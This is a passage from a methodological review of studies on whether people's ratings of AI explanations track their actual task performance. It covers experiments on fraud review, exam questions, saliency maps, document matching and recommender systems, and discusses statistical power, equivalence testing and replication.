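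Ai and colleagues then divided 144 people into three groups. Forty learned by practicing, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water systems and for searches of an ordered list. The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks, so neither kind of explanation clearly helped.

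In a later, exploratory analysis, the researchers looked at only the 56 people who had done well on their first question. On circuits, those who read the experts' explanations chose better tests than the other two groups, while those who read the models' explanations did no better than those who read none. Ai and colleagues suspect that the models' longer explanations took more effort to follow than they saved. The judges had marked down very technical language, but their criteria didn't penalize explanations that were more complicated than the task.

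A subgroup that researchers chose after the main result came out negative is weak evidence. The ratings and the trial also don't match exactly, because the judges used the experts' explanations as model answers and scored templates for other tasks. Still, the study shows that high ratings didn't guarantee a benefit to learners. A more direct warning about judges came when the researchers read the top-scoring explanations for one part of the task and found that several made the critical error of ignoring how the circuit was connected.

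Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, compared judges' ratings of written narratives with judges' own performance. The narratives explained forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In an earlier study, similar narratives had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence. The researchers gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 several tasks based on 60 forecasts, with and without the narratives, and collected 2,730 judgments. The judges saw the data behind the forecast in every condition.

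| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate an error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a useful gain. In a separate test, judges estimated errors correctly 45.0% of the time with no narrative, 47.9% with the right one, and 45.8% with one written for a different week. The group without narratives had the same information as the one that scored 41.7% in the table, so a three-point difference between conditions means little. Narratives for the wrong week raised the judges' confidence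 almost as much as the right ones did, though this increase narrowly missed significance.

The last row shows the clearest result. The researchers created unreliable forecasts by altering the household's past electricity use, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The narratives described these forecasts as if they made sense, and with these narratives the judges noticed only half as many of the bad forecasts. Rating how well the narratives read would not have revealed this.

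Lukassen and colleagues had no human participants and call for studies with people. They think fluent writing might mislead people even more than it misled the judges. That is plausible, but the judges in Hong and Roth's experiment predicted poorly how much explanations helped people, and they could be equally poor at predicting how much explanations mislead them.

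## Do ratings track what people can do?

Researchers who report only ratings usually want readers to conclude that the better-rated explanation is more useful. Critics reply that people are poor judges of what helps them. Each side can cite experiments, partly because "ratings track performance" can mean three different things:

- The explanation method with the higher ratings also helps people more.
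- People who give higher ratings perform better.
- A person performs better on the items whose explanations they rate higher.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Four moderators at the booking site each decide on 100 reviews and rate every explanation from 1 to 7. Two see highlights and two see written reasons. The last two columns split each moderator's reviews into the 50 with the explanations they rated higher and the 50 with those they rated lower.

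| Moderator | Explanation | Average rating | Correct decisions | Correct on higher-rated half | Correct on lower-rated half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Highlights | 2 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Ben | Highlights | 4 | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Carla | Written reasons | 4 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Dev | Written reasons | 6 | 70% | 60% | 80% |

The written reasons were rated higher on average than the highlights (5 against 3), but the moderators who saw written reasons were less accurate (60% against 70%). Within each pair, the moderator who gave higher ratings was more accurate, but all four moderators were less accurate on the reviews whose explanations they rated higher. Pooling the four moderators gives a correlation of 0.32 between average rating and accuracy, which describes none of these results.

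A designer choosing between highlights and written reasons needs to compare methods, while a manager who wants to know which moderators understand the classifier needs to compare people. A moderator inclined to accept a flag because its explanation seems good is relying on a comparison between items.

### Whether the better-rated method helps more

One way to test ratings is to include an explanation that can't help anyone. In an experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the largest total payout. They practiced on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third also read explanations with new information about how payouts work, a third read explanations that added nothing, and a third read none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

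People who read the useful explanations made smaller errors than those who read the empty ones (p = 0.0025), but the two groups were equally satisfied. In a companion study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations again improved performance, but the ratings didn't differ between people who had explanations and people who had none.

These results are fairly convincing evidence that ratings missed a difference that mattered. The evidence that the useful explanations beat no explanation is weaker. In the pension study, the difference in error narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), although bonus payments based on the same answers were significantly higher. The explanations in that study also taught people about pension rules rather than a machine-learning model.

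Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three kinds of heat map for an image classifier. Grad-CAM colors the broad regions that influenced the output, LIME marks separate patches, and guided backpropagation mostly traces edges. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw one kind. For each of 12 types of object, they looked at three images with heat maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that type, and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly. At the end they filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The researchers also scored the maps with seven computed metrics, such as how much the classifier's confidence falls when the highlighted pixels are removed.

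| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which it scored best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Kares and colleagues conclude that three ways of evaluating heat maps give conflicting results. Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, but satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Guided backpropagation did best on the metrics.

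The metrics seem to be a poor guide to what people can do. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, people made better estimates when the maps were less stable under small changes to the image, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Satisfaction scores, however, were consistent with the task results. Their averages fall in the same order, and the confidence intervals are compatible with a Grad-CAM lead of up to about a third of a point. The questionnaire may have been less sensitive than the tasks, and even the tasks showed only small differences. No group worked without heat maps, so it's unclear from this study whether any of them helped.

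Ratings can also be similar when the gap in performance is larger. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants used explanations of an AI agent's behavior to work out which goal the agent was pursuing. Two explanation methods received similar ratings, but participants were about 20 percentage points more accurate with one of them.

Outright reversals are harder to find. The best-known is the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. A review of heat-map studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), warns that which method does better can depend on the measure, but it cites the same experiment, so its warning isn't independent evidence.

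### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves.

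Each participant judged a language model's answers to eight problems, four of which it had got wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems plus four drawn at random from a larger set. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace
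- the answer with a one-sided justification, written by a second model that had been told to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not

After judging each answer, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| Condition | Called helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
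|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | n/a | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

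Suppose people shown one-sided justifications judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. At the rates in the table, they accept 74 of the right answers and 58 of the wrong ones, or 132 in all. False trust is 58/132, or 43.9%.

False trust differs from the rate of overreliance, which is 58% here, because it also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this experiment, false trust would fall to 8%, although the explanations would be no better at exposing errors. The measure is useful for comparing conditions within this experiment, where the model was right half the time in every condition, but not for comparing studies with different models.

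Participants called the one-sided justifications helpful more often than the full traces, by 26.5 percentage points, but their accuracy in judging answers was 2.1 points lower with the justifications. With 25 people judging eight answers each, there were about 200 judgments per condition. If those judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the difference in helpfulness and 10 points for the difference in accuracy. The difference in helpfulness is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but either kind of explanation could be better for accuracy. The true margins are probably wider, because judgments by the same person tend to be alike.

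The other differences in accuracy are also inconclusive. Even the 6.6-point gap between the best explanations and the answer alone is smaller than its margin of error of almost 10 points. The results section has no significance tests. The experiment therefore shows that a large difference in ratings can come with little or no difference in accuracy, but not that people judge answers better with the explanations they find less helpful.

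Some of the paper's stronger statements don't match its figures. Palod and colleagues report in the introduction that traces and one-sided justifications "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone, but in the table every kind of explanation has lower false trust than the answer alone. The one-sided justifications did raise acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%, but they raised acceptance of right ones by more. Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the summaries did this too, by a smaller margin. The two-sided explanations look the most promising, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

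### A case where ratings and accuracy agreed

In a study of law-school admission questions, Cohen and colleagues found that the explanations people rated highest also helped them most. Students who saw more than the model's answer rated understanding, clarity and trust from 1 to 5. Those who saw only the answer were right 48.5% of the time.

| What students saw with the answer | Understanding | Clarity | Trust | Accuracy |
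|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's explanation | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 55.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 | 47.0% |

The model's explanations came first in every column. This could be luck, since the top-rated of three options would also be the most accurate one time in three by chance. But their accuracy lead over the expert's explanations is much more certain than any lead in Palod and colleagues' study, at 17 points with a margin of error of about 9 if the answers were independent. The ratings also differed significantly for understanding and clarity, though not for trust. The measures agree less on second place, because students trusted the probabilities more than the expert's explanations but were less accurate with them.

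Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison on visual pattern puzzles with 100 other students. This time students rated the probabilities highest on all three questions, including 4.42 for clarity, compared with 3.50 for written explanations and 3.43 for heat maps. The students who saw the probabilities were also the most accurate, at 60.5%. So both the highest-rated kind of help and the kind with the best results changed with the task. The change in results is tentative, because accuracy with the different kinds of AI help ranged only from 53.5% to 60.5%, and the differences weren't significant.

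Research on ordinary software gives some further support for ratings. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that people generally performed better with interfaces they had a higher opinion of. In one of the exceptions, people preferred a slower way of entering data as long as it was no more than 20% slower. Pal and colleagues found that people preferred traces that led other models to agree, but this is weaker support because the study didn't test what people could do with the traces.

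People sometimes give the more useful explanation the higher rating. They did so for the law-school questions, but not for the meals in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether people who give higher ratings do better

Schuff and colleagues developed a six-statement questionnaire about how predictable people find a system. One statement is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They used the questionnaire in an experiment with 200 people and a classifier that judged whether texts were positive or negative. They varied whether people saw explanations and how randomly the classifier behaved, and tested whether people could predict its outputs.

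People who rated the system as more predictable predicted it better, but explanations made it feel more predictable without improving people's predictions. The questionnaire was therefore useful for identifying who understood the system but misleading about whether the explanations had helped. Hong and Roth found a similar mismatch, with a large rise in confidence but a two-point rise in accuracy.

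People who give higher ratings can also score higher on tasks, even when ratings don't show which explanation helps more. Some people learn a system faster than others, and they may notice this and rate their understanding higher. If an explanation raises everyone's rating by the same amount without improving their ability, the faster learners will still have the higher ratings and the higher scores. A positive correlation between people is therefore weak support for using ratings to compare explanations.

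Ratings can also miss a loss of ability. When Schuff and colleagues made the system more random, people predicted it less accurately but didn't rate it as less predictable.

When researchers find a correlation between people's ratings and their performance, it is usually modest. Baer and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.24 between ratings and prediction accuracy overall, and up to 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people, and 0.43 for about 18%. A manager who used such ratings to decide which moderators needed more training would often choose the wrong ones.

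The wording of the rating question also matters. In Schuff and colleagues' experiment, people who found the system more predictable predicted it more accurately, but those who trusted it more predicted it less accurately.

### Whether people do better on the items they rate higher

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted a model's output better when they had rated its explanation higher, though they couldn't rule out a useful relationship. Palod and colleagues' data suggest the relationship may depend on the kind of explanation.

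| Explanation | Correct judgments when called helpful | Correct judgments when not |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided | 64.0% | 50.9% |
| Summary | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Full trace | 55.8% | 66.7% |

People were more accurate when they rated a two-sided explanation helpful, and less accurate when they rated a trace helpful. Both gaps could be due to chance, because the 13-point gap for two-sided explanations has a margin of error of at least 15 points, and the 11-point gap for traces has one of at least 13. The table also pools everyone's responses, so it mixes differences between items with differences between people who often say "helpful" and people who rarely do.

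Participants' helpfulness ratings were much more closely related to whether they accepted the answer. The published percentages for traces fit 200 judgments, and participants called the trace helpful in 113 of them. The percentages also imply that, of the 100 wrong answers, participants accepted 43 of the 51 that came with a trace they called helpful, but only 11 of the other 49.

Helpfulness ratings were only loosely related to whether the answer was right. Participants called the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. Palod and colleagues interpret this as people finding a trace convincing and therefore accepting its conclusion. The influence could also run the other way. Participants judged the answer before they rated the explanation, so those who had just decided that an answer was right may have been more inclined to call the trace helpful.

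People's confidence can be an equally unreliable guide to their accuracy. In the study of AI agents' goals, participants who felt more confident were more accurate with one explanation method but less accurate with another. Users who learned to trust their confidence with the first method would therefore be misled with the second.

### Why ratings and performance come apart

One proposed reason is that people respond to how an explanation is written. Palod and colleagues suspect that traces persuade because they resemble the way an expert works through a problem, and that justifications persuade because developers train language models to produce text people like. They didn't test either idea.

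Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, showed that an invented explanation can do well. Their system recommended films by following links in a database, for example from a film the user had watched, through its genre, to another film. A language model then wrote the explanation. In the baseline version, the researchers gave the model the actual link. In another, they gave it neither the link nor the user's viewing history, and told it only to make the system transparent to a lay user. The model made up films the user had supposedly watched or genres they supposedly liked.

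Each of the 216 participants saw one version and rated how much they agreed with six statements about each of eight explanations. The invented explanations had the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, and those based on the real link had the lowest, 3.12. Across all versions, participants agreed most with the statement that the explanation would help them identify when recommendations were wrong.

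The study shows that people can rate an explanation highly for its detail without being able to tell whether the detail is true. It doesn't show that they prefer false explanations as such, because the factual ones averaged a single sentence of about 28 words, and ratings rose with length (a correlation of 0.46). Participants were also judging recommendations meant for somebody else, and might have noticed an invented history if it had been their own. The study didn't test whether people could do anything with the explanations.

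People seem to like text that is detailed but still organized for a reader. Neither ease of reading nor length alone explains this preference. Wardatzky and colleagues found that harder texts got higher ratings, and Palod and colleagues' participants called the full traces helpful less often than the much shorter summaries.

Extra effort can improve people's performance while lowering their ratings. Schuff and colleagues describe a classroom experiment in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. The researchers who ran it thought the students had mistaken the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. Similarly, an explanation that makes moderators compare a review with several examples might teach them more than one they can read in a second, but get lower ratings. Buçinca and colleagues gave a similar account of their reversal.

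The most basic difficulty is that users can't see the model's real reasons. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants said that 83% of the one-sided justifications had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Those justifications came from a different model, which had seen only the problem and the answer. Participants could judge whether the argument made sense, but not whether it described what the first model had done. Their ratings on that question were therefore wrong as reports of understanding, whether or not they tracked performance.

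### When agreement is most likely

Ratings are most believable when users can check the explanation against something in front of them, such as the wording of a law-school question. This may be why Cohen and colleagues found agreement there, although their two tasks also differed in models and explanations. Knowing the subject probably helps too. In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown one-sided justifications judged 76.9% of answers correctly when they had said they knew the solution, and 51.2% when they had said they couldn't solve the problem.

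Agreement is also more likely when the explanation is accurate, as in Baer and colleagues' experiment. Unfortunately, users can't usually tell whether it is.

Asking people about the ability being tested should also help. Asking whether they can predict a system is closer to a prediction test than asking whether they trust it, and Schuff and colleagues' results support this. But even answers to a well-chosen question didn't reveal that explanations had not improved people's predictions.

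Finally, a questionnaire is more likely to identify the more useful explanation when the difference in usefulness is large. The 17-point lead in the law-school study was easier to detect than the differences of two or three points between heat maps. But questionnaires can miss even a large difference. People in the pension study were just as satisfied with explanations that contained no new information.

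## How choices within a study change its verdict

User studies of explanations often produce conflicting results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites the survey by Rong and colleagues, which found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and the joint performance of people and AI. The results differ partly because researchers test different explanations on different tasks. But two studies can also reach different conclusions when they give the same people the same kind of task.

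### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who review orders for an online retailer. A model scores each order for its risk of fraud, and the analysts decide on the orders with inconclusive scores. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested the same analysts under conditions closer to their normal work.

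Both studies had three stages. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, such as the shipping address. They then saw the model's score as well, and finally the score with an explanation listing the six details that influenced it most. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

In the first study, half of the orders were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or decline them. Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes:

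- They kept the real fraud rate among such orders, about 15%.
- They let analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- They measured lost revenue as well as accuracy.
- They added explanations that listed random details or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.
- They used 500 orders in each condition, up from 200 or 300.

| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per order | 2024: accuracy | 2024: seconds per order | 2024: lost revenue |
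|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With random details | n/a | n/a | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | n/a | n/a | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

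In the first study, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate, though it didn't clearly reduce lost revenue. Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or revenue, and those from SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per order. The analysts still felt more confident with explanations than with the score alone.

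Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier study's, which they say found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But Jesus and colleagues, who ran that earlier study, report that the gains over the score alone, of 5.5 to 8.7 points, were not significant. The studies disagree most clearly about the score, but even there the fall from 62.0% to 51.0% had a p-value of 0.08 and counts as significant only because Jesus and colleagues used a threshold of 0.10.

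The new measure of lost revenue weights each mistake by its cost. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, declining a legitimate order costs 0.8 times its value, because some customers leave for good, and approving a fraudulent one costs three times its value. A legitimate order is worth four times its value in all, since the customer will probably buy again. So:

lost revenue = (0.8 × legitimate value declined + 3 × fraudulent value approved) / (4 × total legitimate value)

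The score raised accuracy without saving much money because it led analysts to decline fewer legitimate orders (12.0% instead of 18.7%) but catch about the same share of the fraud, and missing fraud is the more expensive mistake. Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would lose about 13% of revenue if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value.

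Too much changed between the two studies to tell how much each change mattered. But we can rescore the first study at the second one's fraud rate if we assume that analysts would catch the same share of fraud and decline the same share of legitimate orders.

| How to score the 2021 study | Details only | Details and score | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 50% fraud (as reported) | 62.0% | 51.0% | 59.7% |
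| Accuracy with 15% fraud | 77.0% | 72.1% | 79.5% |
| Lost revenue with 15% fraud | 11.6% | 13.8% | 11.5% |

Depending on the row, the same behavior makes SHAP look slightly worse than the order details alone, slightly better, or about the same. These differences are small enough to be chance, and analysts might behave differently if they met less fraud. Still, a researcher who reported only one row could draw a conclusion that the other two don't support.

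### Stand-ins for peer reviewers

Some of the same researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, also studied how to help organizers of scientific conferences match papers to reviewers. Chen and Talwalkar recall in a blog post about both projects that the fraud study was hard to organize because analysts had to take time from their regular work. The researchers therefore began the second project with a proxy task and crowd workers.

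In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people to read a short summary and pick which of three news articles it described. Everyone saw a model's score for how well each article matched. One group saw only these scores, and the others also saw one of four kinds of highlights. SHAP marked the words that influenced the score, and a summarization program marked key sentences. Two methods the researchers designed for the task marked sentences similar to those in the summary.

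On the 12 hard questions, where the articles differed only in small details, participants without highlights were right 46.6% of the time. SHAP lowered this to 35.2% and the key sentences to 36.7%, while the better of the two task-specific methods raised it to 58.6%. All these differences were significant. On the four easy questions, the groups performed about equally well, so a study with only easy questions would have missed both the harm and the benefit.

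The successful highlights showed people where to look in the articles, which is useful for this task whatever the model does, but they didn't explain the model. At the time of the blog post, the researchers planned to test these highlights in more realistic peer-review settings. The highlights might work less well there, because matching a paper to a reviewer requires judging long, technical publications, while crowd workers can read a news article easily.

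### What researchers compare the explanation with

In the first fraud study, accuracy with SHAP explanations was 2.3 points lower than with no AI, but 8.7 points higher than with the score alone. In the second, it was 5.3 points higher than with no AI and 0.3 points lower than with the score alone.

If the control group works without AI, any effect of the model's predictions is counted as an effect of the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize a 2018 study of five anesthesiologists for this reason. The doctors did better with predictions and explanations than with neither, but the study had no condition with predictions alone. A no-AI control does make sense for a company deciding whether to install the whole system.

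An explanation usually looks less useful when compared with a more demanding control, such as random highlights or a simple display of examples. In the hotel-review study that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, random highlights gave people most of the benefit of real ones. In the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, people who studied a plain display of sorted pictures did about as well as those who saw counterfactuals.

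### What people can do without help

Explanations have little room to help when people already do well. Guo and colleagues estimate that, without explanations, people's decisions about the hotel reviews reflected only about a fifth of the useful information in them, which left room for improvement. On the beer and book reviews, where people did well without explanations, adding them changed average accuracy by no more than 2 points. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, found that explanations of group recommendations didn't improve understanding, but their control group already scored high. Altering test questions in a way that makes the answers easy to guess can also leave explanations little room to help.

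Harder tasks tend to make explanations look more useful, but only up to a point. If people can't make sense of the input even with help, they will guess in every condition.

### How often the AI is wrong

Explanations can lead people to accept more of an AI's advice, whether right or wrong, so the AI's error rate can determine whether the explanations look helpful. In the matching experiment, the article the model scored highest was the right one for only a third of the hard questions, no better than chance. Participants who saw SHAP highlights did about as badly as the model, possibly because the highlights drew their attention to the text that most affected its scores. Highlights from a more accurate model might have helped.

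Researchers therefore have to decide how many mistakes to show. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany, about evaluating explanations. For a proposed study of medical images, the participants suggested three mistakes in 20 cases, because users may lose trust in a system that makes many more. For a study of hospital triage, they suggested using an AI that is right 80% of the time and separating the results for its right and wrong advice.

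These rates are more realistic than 50%, but if 25 people each see three mistakes, a group provides only 75 responses to wrong advice. The margin of error for a difference between two such groups is about 16 percentage points, even if every response is independent. If each person sees ten mistakes, it falls to about 9 points. A study of overreliance may therefore need an unrealistic number of mistakes. If so, researchers should also calculate what the results would be at a realistic rate.

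### Who takes part and what earns a bonus

Experts may gain less from explanations than lay people because they already know where to look, or they may gain more because they can tell when an explanation makes no sense. Which group gains more probably depends on the task. Neither the fraud studies nor the matching experiment compared experts with lay people, so they can't answer this question.

Using experts also affects how widely the results apply. With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues couldn't assign different people to different conditions, so they assigned orders at random. Their analysis accounted for differences between the analysts, and these three were the only analysts who did this job. But even with 500 orders per condition, the study can't show how a fourth analyst would respond. The stages also came in a fixed sequence, with the useless explanations last, when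 the analysts may already have learned to ignore explanations.

The Dagstuhl participants thought that crowd workers could stand in for job applicants in a study of a hiring system, but doubted that they could stand in for hiring managers.

Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to study an explanation they might otherwise skip. This should favor explanations that take effort to understand but contain something useful. But if the AI is more accurate than the participants, the bonus also rewards them for accepting everything it suggests.

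The bonus in the matching experiment also rewarded speed. A correct answer within 30 seconds earned 50% more than the basic payment for that question, and the bonus fell to zero after two minutes. This suits a task that people do in a hurry, but it favors highlights that readers can use at a glance. Kim, Chen and colleagues didn't vary the payment, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### How many comparisons a study makes

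When explanations have no effect, the chance of at least one false positive in *k* independent tests, each with a threshold of 0.05, is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If no explanation has any effect, the chance that at least one independent test gives a p-value below 0.05 is 19% for four tests and 43% for 11. Researchers who compare many explanations on many measures will therefore tend to find that something works, unless they use a stricter threshold. Kim, Chen and colleagues corrected for their four comparisons with the control group, which required p-values below about 0.013. Their largest was 0.0056.

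Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect because it sets a stricter threshold. Testing fewer explanations on one main measure partly avoids this problem.

### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if the effect is real. Suppose people predict a model correctly 57% of the time without explanations, about the rate in the BERT control group of Arora and colleagues, and explanations raise this to 62%. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of independent responses in each group is approximately:

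*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.57 and *p*₂ is 0.62. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. The answer is about 1,500 responses per group.

If each person gives 30 responses, it might seem that 50 people would be enough. But some people are better at the task than others, so 30 answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of 30 people. The required number of responses rises by a factor called the design effect:

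design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of responses per person and ρ is the correlation between responses by the same person. With 30 responses per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 2.45. Each group then needs about 3,700 responses, or about 123 people.

Groups of 25, like those of Arora and colleagues, fall far short of this. Their 750 responses would carry about as much information as 306 independent ones, giving the study roughly a 24% chance of detecting the 5-point gain. It could reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more. If a study this small finds a significant gain, it will probably overestimate the gain's size, because a difference has to reach almost 8 points to be significant.

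Asking more questions helps less than recruiting more people. Even with unlimited questions per person, each group would need about 75 people. If the correlation were 0.10, a study asking 30 questions per person would need 196 people per group. With a correlation of 0.05 and a correction for four comparisons, it would need about 174.

A study's verdict also depends on how large an effect it was planned to detect. Kim, Chen and colleagues used pilot data to choose groups of 55, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points with 80% power. Jesus and colleagues planned for a difference of 15 points, so it isn't surprising that gains of 5.5 to 8.7 points were not significant.

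### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

A result that isn't significant can mean that the effect is small or that the study was too imprecise to find it. The confidence interval helps to tell these apart. The two fraud studies can be compared by combining the three explanation methods in each and treating every decision as independent. In the first, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with explanations than with the score alone (95% interval about −0.4 to 14.9). In the second, the difference was −0.2 points (about −4.1 to 3.7). Neither result is significant, but the first is compatible with a large benefit, while the second mostly rules one out.

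An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two conditions is too small to matter in practice. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large. If both are significant at 0.05, they can conclude that the conditions are practically equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

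In the second fraud study, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy with and without explanations runs from about −3.5 to 3.1 points. The two conditions would be equivalent with a margin of 5 points, but the result would be inconclusive with a margin of 3, so researchers must choose the margin before they see the results. This calculation doesn't cover lost revenue, which varies more because a few large orders can dominate it.

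A non-inferiority test checks only for a loss of accuracy. It would suit a company that is legally required to provide explanations and wants to check that they don't harm decisions. Using the data from the second fraud study, such a company could rule out a 5-point loss but not a 3-point one.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the beer reviews, highlights supporting both possible answers lowered accuracy by 2 points, with an interval from 1 to 3. The interval excludes zero, so the loss is significant, but it is well within a 5-point margin.

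Showing equivalence takes at least as many people as finding an effect. In the prediction example, if explanations made no difference, researchers would need about 137 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. A study with 25 people per group would almost never succeed.

### Preregistration and replication

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before they collect data. This prevents them from trying several measures and reporting only the one that worked. Kim, Chen and colleagues preregistered their study and tested their hypotheses on the hard questions alone. If they had chosen those questions after seeing the results, the findings would be much less convincing. A preregistered study can still use an unrealistic task or a weak control.

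Replication can reveal such weaknesses. Barile, Najafian and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations*, repeated a study of systems that recommend a restaurant to a group of friends. Such a system follows a rule, such as choosing the restaurant with the highest total rating or the one that the group's least satisfied member likes best. The earlier researchers had concluded that explanations of certain rules made recommendations seem most fair and satisfying. Barile and colleagues added a condition without explanations to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the rule.

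In a study by Barile and colleagues, ratings from 399 people depended strongly on the rule the system used to choose a restaurant for a group of friends, but not on whether the rule was explained. Ratings were lowest when the system chose a restaurant that one friend had given five stars and the other three had given one. Barile and colleagues don't conclude that explanations are useless, because everyone could judge the recommendation from a small table of the friends' ratings, so an explanation had little to add.

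This replication also changed the number of conditions each participant saw, from several to one, and what they rated, from the explanation to the recommendation. As with the fraud studies, readers can't tell which change produced the different result. A more informative replication would change one choice at a time, or include both versions in the same experiment. For instance, fraud analysts could review one set of orders with 50% fraud and another with 15%, using the same explanations for both.

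Such studies are rare. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Nava Tintarev, who worked on the restaurant study, said that research on explanations has few replications and that the baseline, procedure and task complexity are important design decisions. The participants outlined studies for medical images, hiring and triage, aiming for experimental designs that other researchers could reuse. For the hiring study, they recommended a power analysis to set the sample size. They left some choices open, including whether to tell users how accurate the AI really is. That choice could change how readily people accept its advice, so two teams using the same outline could get different results.
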